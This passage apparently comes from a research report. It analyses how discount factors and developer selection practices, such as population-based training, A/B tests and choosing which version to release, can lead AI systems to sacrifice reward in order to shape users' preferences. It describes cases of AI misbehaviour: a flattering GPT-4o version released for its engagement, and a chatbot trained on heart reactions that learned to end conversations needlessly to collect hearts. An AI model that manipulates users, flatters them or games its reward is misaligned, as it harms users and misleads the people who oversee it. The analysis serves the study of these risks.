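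Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, also combine many discount factors but change the weights as the episode goes on. After t steps, they multiply the original weight on each γ by γ^t and rescale. If γ is a chance of survival, this is the update that Bayes' rule requires. With k = 0.4, half of the weight is on discount factors above 0.76 at the start and above 0.94 after eight steps.

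Moghimi and colleagues arrive at these weights differently, by holding the agent to the objective it had at the start of the episode. Their agent scored higher in 39 of 50 Atari games than a version that kept the weights fixed, as Fedus and colleagues had done, with a mean improvement of 39.89% and a median of 18.14%. It also did considerably better than an agent that knew the time but still used the inconsistent objective. These games don't have users with unknown loyalty, so the results show that consistent weights can help an agent learn, but not how much a system would gain by learning who is likely to stay.

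A finite set of discount factors also brings back a limit on the sacrifice, because the estimated chance of survival cannot exceed the largest γ in the set, however long the user stays. If the largest γ is 0.99, the break-even sacrifice never exceeds 99 times the gain.

### Telling the two kinds of system apart

Hyperbolic weights therefore do not show that a system will abandon its plans. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that "hyperbolic discounting" can describe either how someone compares different choices on a single date or how they judge the same choice as its date approaches. Sozou's argument explains only the comparisons made on a single date.

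It predicts the opposite of the familiar change of mind. In an example that Dasgupta and Maskin discuss, someone decides in February to do seven hours of tax work on 1 April instead of eight hours on 15 April. Many people would want to postpone the work as 1 April approached. But if the person discounts the later date only because the task might disappear, for example because Congress repeals the tax, then every week without a repeal makes a repeal less likely. By the end of March, the person should be even more determined not to postpone.

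Halevy notes that every experiment on declining impatience he knew of took place at a single point in time. So did the questionnaires about money that researchers gave to language models. Such answers can show the shape of the weights on one date, but they can't distinguish the two kinds of system, which have the same weights on that date.

Offering the same dated choice again later distinguishes a restarting system from an updating one. Suppose both have k = 0.4 at the start, and each must choose between a reward of 10 at step 10 and a reward of 12 at step 11. At the start, these are worth 2 and 2.22, so both systems prefer the 12. At step 10, the restarting system values the 12 at 8.57 and switches to the 10, while the updating system values it at 11.1 and keeps its choice. In *Four days later in Cincinnati*, Read, Frederick and Airoldi study people with longitudinal tests, which follow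 the same participants over time.

The rewards have to stay the same between the two offers. Tannira and Bettencourt show that a reward that grows more slowly looks just like heavier discounting, so a system that has learned the gain will be smaller could seem to have become impatient.

A reversal can also be sensible if the system has learned something about timing. Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird that waits for blackberries, although raspberries will probably ripen sooner, partly because the blackberries might ripen early. As time passes and the blackberries stay unripe, the chance of early ripening shrinks, and the bird does better to switch to the raspberries. A recommender might likewise drop a long campaign because the early success that had helped justify it did not come. A researcher would have to rule out such new information before attributing a reversal to discounting.

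A system committed to its original hyperbolic weights would also pass the test of the dated choice. A researcher could distinguish it from a system that updates by introducing a new user. With m = 2.5 and g = 1, after 100 steps both systems would immediately give up as much as 102.5 to change a user who had been there from the beginning. For a user who had just arrived, the committed system would give up just as much, because it counts time from its own start, while the updating system would give up only 2.5.

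## When the stated criterion is not the one that governs behaviour

A system's code may contain a discount factor, but developers also weigh earlier reward against later reward when they compare candidate policies, copy the successful ones and decide which version to release. If their weights differ from those set by the discount factor, the discount factor can be a poor guide to how much reward the system will give up to change someone's preferences.

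### Averaging away the discount factor

Suppose a developer wants to give each of several policies a single score. A policy's discounted value depends on the state it starts from, so the developer averages the values over all states, weighting each by the share of time the policy spends there in the long run. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* explains that this score equals the policy's average reward divided by 1 − γ, a result also in Sutton and Barto's textbook.

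To see why, draw the starting state at random according to those long-run shares. The state one step later then has the same distribution, and so does every state after it. The expected reward at every step is therefore the average reward, r̄, and the discounted total is

r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ).

For a given γ, every policy's average reward is divided by the same number, so the policies rank in order of average reward whether γ is 0.99 or 0.

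In the closer bargain with γ = 0.9, when the person still has their original preferences, doing nothing is worth 100 to the system and shaping at once is worth 99, so the system should leave the person alone. But under the shaping policy the original state is transient and has zero weight in the developer's average. The average is therefore the value of the changed state, 110, however large the sacrifice made to reach it. The developer compares 110 with 100 and picks the shaping policy.

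The same argument works for any weights with a finite sum, if that sum replaces 1/(1 − γ). For a present-biased system with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, the sum is 10.5. The shaping policy scores 115.5 and the do-nothing policy scores 105, but a naive system with these weights would postpone shaping forever. Hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so the argument does not cover them.

The result depends on scoring each policy in the states it produces. Suppose the developer instead scores both policies on the same fixed mix of people, 30% with the original preferences and 70% with the changed ones. Both policies are worth 110 for people with the changed preferences, so any difference in score comes from the other 30%. Shaping scores 106.7 and doing nothing scores 107, and the ordinary break-even sacrifice applies again. A developer who tests each version on its own long-standing users is therefore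 using a different criterion from one who tests all versions on the same sample.

γ still matters to how a system learns. Q-learning and a similar algorithm, Sarsa, pick the action that looks best from the current state, without averaging over states. In the paper's example, they choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps. They take the 1 if γ is low and the 2 if it is high enough. In the closer bargain at γ = 0.9, they would leave the person alone if they had learned the values correctly.

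### A missing factor in common training code

Policy-gradient algorithms adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that should raise its expected reward. If the objective is the discounted reward from the start of an episode, the correct update multiplies the contribution of the decision at step t by γ^t. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) found that implementations of a set of popular algorithms omit this factor, and that only one of the eight accompanying papers acknowledged the omission.

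With γ = 0, the stated objective counts only the first reward of each episode, but the usual update treats every step as if it were the first. This does no harm if the system can learn a separate choice for each state, because the best choice in one state doesn't depend on how much weight the update gives to another. A neural network, though, uses the same parameters in many states, so an update for one state can change what the network does in others.

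Nota and Thomas construct a case with γ = 0 and a single parameter. The update at the first state pushes the policy towards the better action, but the update at the second state pushes twice as hard the other way. The policy ends up with a first reward of −1 instead of a possible 1, and a total of −99 instead of a possible 99, which makes it the worst possible policy with or without discounting. Nota and Thomas also prove that the usual update need not be the gradient of any objective, so a system trained this way may have no criterion from which to calculate a break-even sacrifice.

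The problem shrinks as γ rises. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves that the mismatch falls at least in proportion to 1 − γ. At γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, the missing factor equals 1, so omitting it has no effect.

### Copying the best of many short-sighted learners

Krueger and colleagues studied what happens when developers add a second learning process around a short-sighted one. Their agent, described earlier, has γ = 0 and plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

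| Reward now | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | ½ | 0 |

An agent with γ = 0 should defect, although it would earn more in the long run by always cooperating. (The paper calls the immediate effect of cooperating β and sets it to −½. This β is part of the reward and has nothing to do with present bias.)

The researchers then used population-based training to run many learners in parallel, each still with γ = 0. After every T steps, this method ranks the learners by their reward at the last step, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies their learning rates.

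The learners almost never cooperated without the copying, but often did with it, provided the population was large and the intervals were short. The populations had 10, 100 or 1,000 learners. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner by chance, and shorter intervals give the procedure more opportunities to copy that learner.

The copying lengthened the effective horizon. A steady cooperator's reward at the last step includes the benefit of having cooperated one step earlier. The cooperator therefore ranks above a steady defector, although neither learner gives that benefit any weight. This is close to the averaging result with γ = 0, because the procedure scores each learner by a single reward in a state the learner brought about.

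In the closer bargain, a learner that shapes the person's preferences at the start of an interval earns 11 at the last step, while one that does nothing earns 10. These figures are the same for any interval of two or more steps and any size of sacrifice, because the sacrifice comes before the last step, which is the one that counts. Each learner's own break-even sacrifice is zero, but the procedure that selects among the learners sets no limit on the sacrifice.

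Krueger and colleagues also tried an outer process that maximised the total reward over the last T steps. Under that rule an early sacrifice does count, and the break-even sacrifice is g(T − 1). The agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1, as one would expect from this formula.

Population-based training produced cooperation even with T = 1, so a longer horizon cannot explain it. Defectors fail to spread because defecting lowers a learner's own reward at the next step. Suppose five learners all cooperate, each earning 0, and one switches to defecting. It earns ½, so the procedure copies it over a cooperator. The copy also earns ½, because the previous move in its new environment was to cooperate, but the original defector now earns −½, so the procedure replaces it with the copy. At the next step both defectors earn −½ and the three cooperators earn 0, so a cooperator replaces one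 of the defectors.

Q-learning can make a similar mistake without any copying, as we saw. In a larger set of 30 runs, it mostly cooperated in 10. But the researchers had to give it a made-up memory of one bad result from defecting at the start, and without a start of this kind it always learned to defect.

Copying also had this effect outside reinforcement learning. In another test, a program predicted two random numbers, and the best prediction for each was 0. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at that step, but it lowered later error by making the other number less variable at the next step. Ordinary training kept the predictions near 0, but population-based training often raised them above 0.5.

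### Moving the learners around

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If there are more copies than steps in an interval, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection. A learner that gives up 10 to change a person then lowers its own rank and raises that of the next learner, which collects the 11.

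In both tests, this brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly the level seen without copying. With Q-learning, it prevented mostly cooperative behaviour in every run. The main exception was the smallest population with T = 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It did not work in their simulation of a news recommender. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, more often from the more loyal types, and the recommender puts one article at the top of the list. Users of that user's type then become more interested in that type of article, and their loyalty changes according to how interested they were in the one shown. A recommender can therefore improve its predictions by learning what users like, by making their interests more predictable, or by driving away the types it finds hard to predict.

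Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time to predict clicks, with and without copying the most accurate ones every ten steps. Copying made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster, and changed interests more overall. Greater accuracy could explain part of this, so the researchers also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Those trained with copying had changed users more at accuracies above 60%, but less at low accuracy.

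Context swapping made no clear difference to these shifts. Without copying, it mainly slowed learning. The researchers think the method is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment start with the same users but become different over time, so the right recommendation in one copy may be wrong in another. This is a serious obstacle to using it with real people, who differ from the start. The simulation is crude, and the results held only if loyalty changed faster than interests.

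### Choosing which version to release

A company can select between learners without population-based training by testing several versions of a product on different users and keeping the one with the best results. Suppose each step is a day, and one version changes each new user's preferences on the first day, as in the closer bargain, while another never does. The company's choice depends on how it compares them.

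| Comparison | Never shapes | Shapes at once | Break-even sacrifice when g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over 7 days | 70 | 66 | 6 |
| Total over 30 days | 300 | 319 | 29 |
| Last 7 days of a 30-day test | 70 | 77 | no limit |
| Total over 7 days, with half the users assigned at random to each version every day | 75.0 | 55.2 | 0 |

A developer might ignore the first three weeks for a good reason, such as letting users get used to a new version, but doing so leaves the sacrifice out of the comparison, however large it was. Choosing the version with the most users left on day 30 has a similar effect, because a sacrifice then counts only if it drives people away.

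Reassigning users every day is a form of context swapping. The version that never shapes users' preferences benefits from the changes the other version makes, so it scores better than it would on its own.

Google has used both kinds of comparison to study how people learn to ignore or trust advertisements. To separate this learning from the immediate effect of showing different ads, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, 2015) showed one group the new ads and another the old ones, usually for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how readily people clicked had to come from their earlier experience.

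To track the change over time, they added a third group that also saw the new ads but consisted of different people every day. These people normally saw the old ads, so they had little chance to learn from the new ones. Comparing this group with the one that always saw the new ads allowed them to measure how far the constant group's habits had changed. In ten such studies, people's readiness to click moved gradually to a new level, roughly along an exponential curve.

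*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold et al., 2015) attributes changes in users' willingness to click on ads to the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked on. Google used the findings to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, giving up clicks on the removed ads in return for users who were more willing to click on the rest. The paper reports that this was good for both users and the business. In this report's terms, it was preference shaping at a sacrifice. The people running the system chose this sacrifice, so inspecting its code for a discount factor would not have revealed it.

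### Chatbots selected for bringing people back

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had also won a comparison between versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers made many candidates and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that people preferred one candidate's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version was too eager to flatter and to keep the conversation going, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off and that the company released it because of good results with users.

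Although training rewarded single responses, OpenAI also considered whether people came back the next day when it chose which model to release. Return visits don't show that the model changed what anyone wanted, since people who already liked flattery would have come back too. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company pays attention to return rates because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

Slingshot AI ran this kind of selection repeatedly on Ash, its mental-health chatbot. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) describe eight rounds in which AI agents studied recent conversations and proposed new instructions for the chatbot. In each round, the company tested up to three proposals on users for about 48 hours and excluded any that did worse on checks for safety or sycophancy. If any of the rest increased the share of users who returned the next day, it kept the one that increased it most.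 After correcting for the tendency of winning proposals to have been lucky, the researchers estimate that this share rose by a relative 13.2% over the eight rounds. The rounds changed only the instructions, so no discount factor was involved.

Meta's social chatbots went through a slower version of the same process. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 generations of a model, eight of which Meta released to the public. In week-long tests, seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. The main reward in training came from annotators' preferences between responses. The researchers also predicted whether a user would reply within ten minutes, but used these predictions only to select training examples. The tests of released models therefore covered a much longer period than the training signals did. Each released model also supplied conversations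 for training the next, so a later model could learn from users whom an earlier one had already changed.

Developers can also choose a short-term reward because it correlates with long-term behaviour. Meta chose the heart emoji that users can attach to a response as a reward for its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later. Similarly, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that a measure of successful sessions on Pinterest rises and falls with the number of days people use the site.

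A correlation of this kind may not hold after training. When Han and colleagues trained a model strongly on predicted hearts, it received 28% more of them, but it also began to end conversations unnecessarily. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users often give a heart when they say goodbye. A model can learn to get more hearts this way without learning to make people want to return.

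### Why real systems may be more short-sighted than planned

Testing during development can also shorten the horizon, because users may change too slowly for a test to detect. In internal slides made public as a US court exhibit, Google (2023) notes that changes in how readily users click on ads usually take weeks to appear. Suppose a gain approaches its full size exponentially with a time constant of 30 days, so that 63% of it is in place after 30 days. The average gain over a two-day test would be about 3% of the eventual gain, compared with 11% over a week and 68% over 90 days. An immediate sacrifice would be visible in full from the first day.

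Short tests can therefore favour the opposite kind of influence, which gains reward first and loses it later, as clickbait does. The GPT-4o update may be an example, since it did well in tests but drew complaints within days of its release.

Even when developers measure the later outcome, it can be hard to tell which action caused it. Zhu and colleagues found in the earlier study of Ash that forecasts of users' return were little help in choosing between replies. Han and colleagues likewise warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model. Nota and Thomas point out that researchers often discount because distant effects are hard to estimate, not because they care less about later reward. In such cases, designers set γ lower than their concern for later reward would justify.

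Selection can still work when individual comparisons are noisy. In *SAGE*, only two of the eight rounds gave a statistically convincing result on their own, but the eight rounds combined did. Even if the standard error of a comparison is as large as the true difference between two versions, the better version wins about 84% of the time. Noise slows selection, but it favours short-term reward only if the long-term measure is noisier. The long-term measure often is noisier, because fewer users remain to be counted and more has happened to them in the meantime.

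Selection between releases is also much rarer than in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Meta released eight models in about nine months. A company testing three candidates at a time is also less likely to find an unusual one than a procedure with 1,000 learners. Between releases, training makes thousands of adjustments based on its own short-term reward. If that reward penalises a sacrifice, training may remove the behaviour before anyone can select for it.

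That protection disappears if developers use what they learn from long tests to rewrite the reward. Hohnhold and colleagues had very few long studies, since each took months, but they used them to build simple models that predict users' eventual reaction from ad quality. Google can measure ad quality immediately, so it could include the predicted reaction in the score it uses to choose ads. A system that maximised this score one step at a time would have γ = 0, but it would still give up immediate reward whenever the predicted change in users was worth more.
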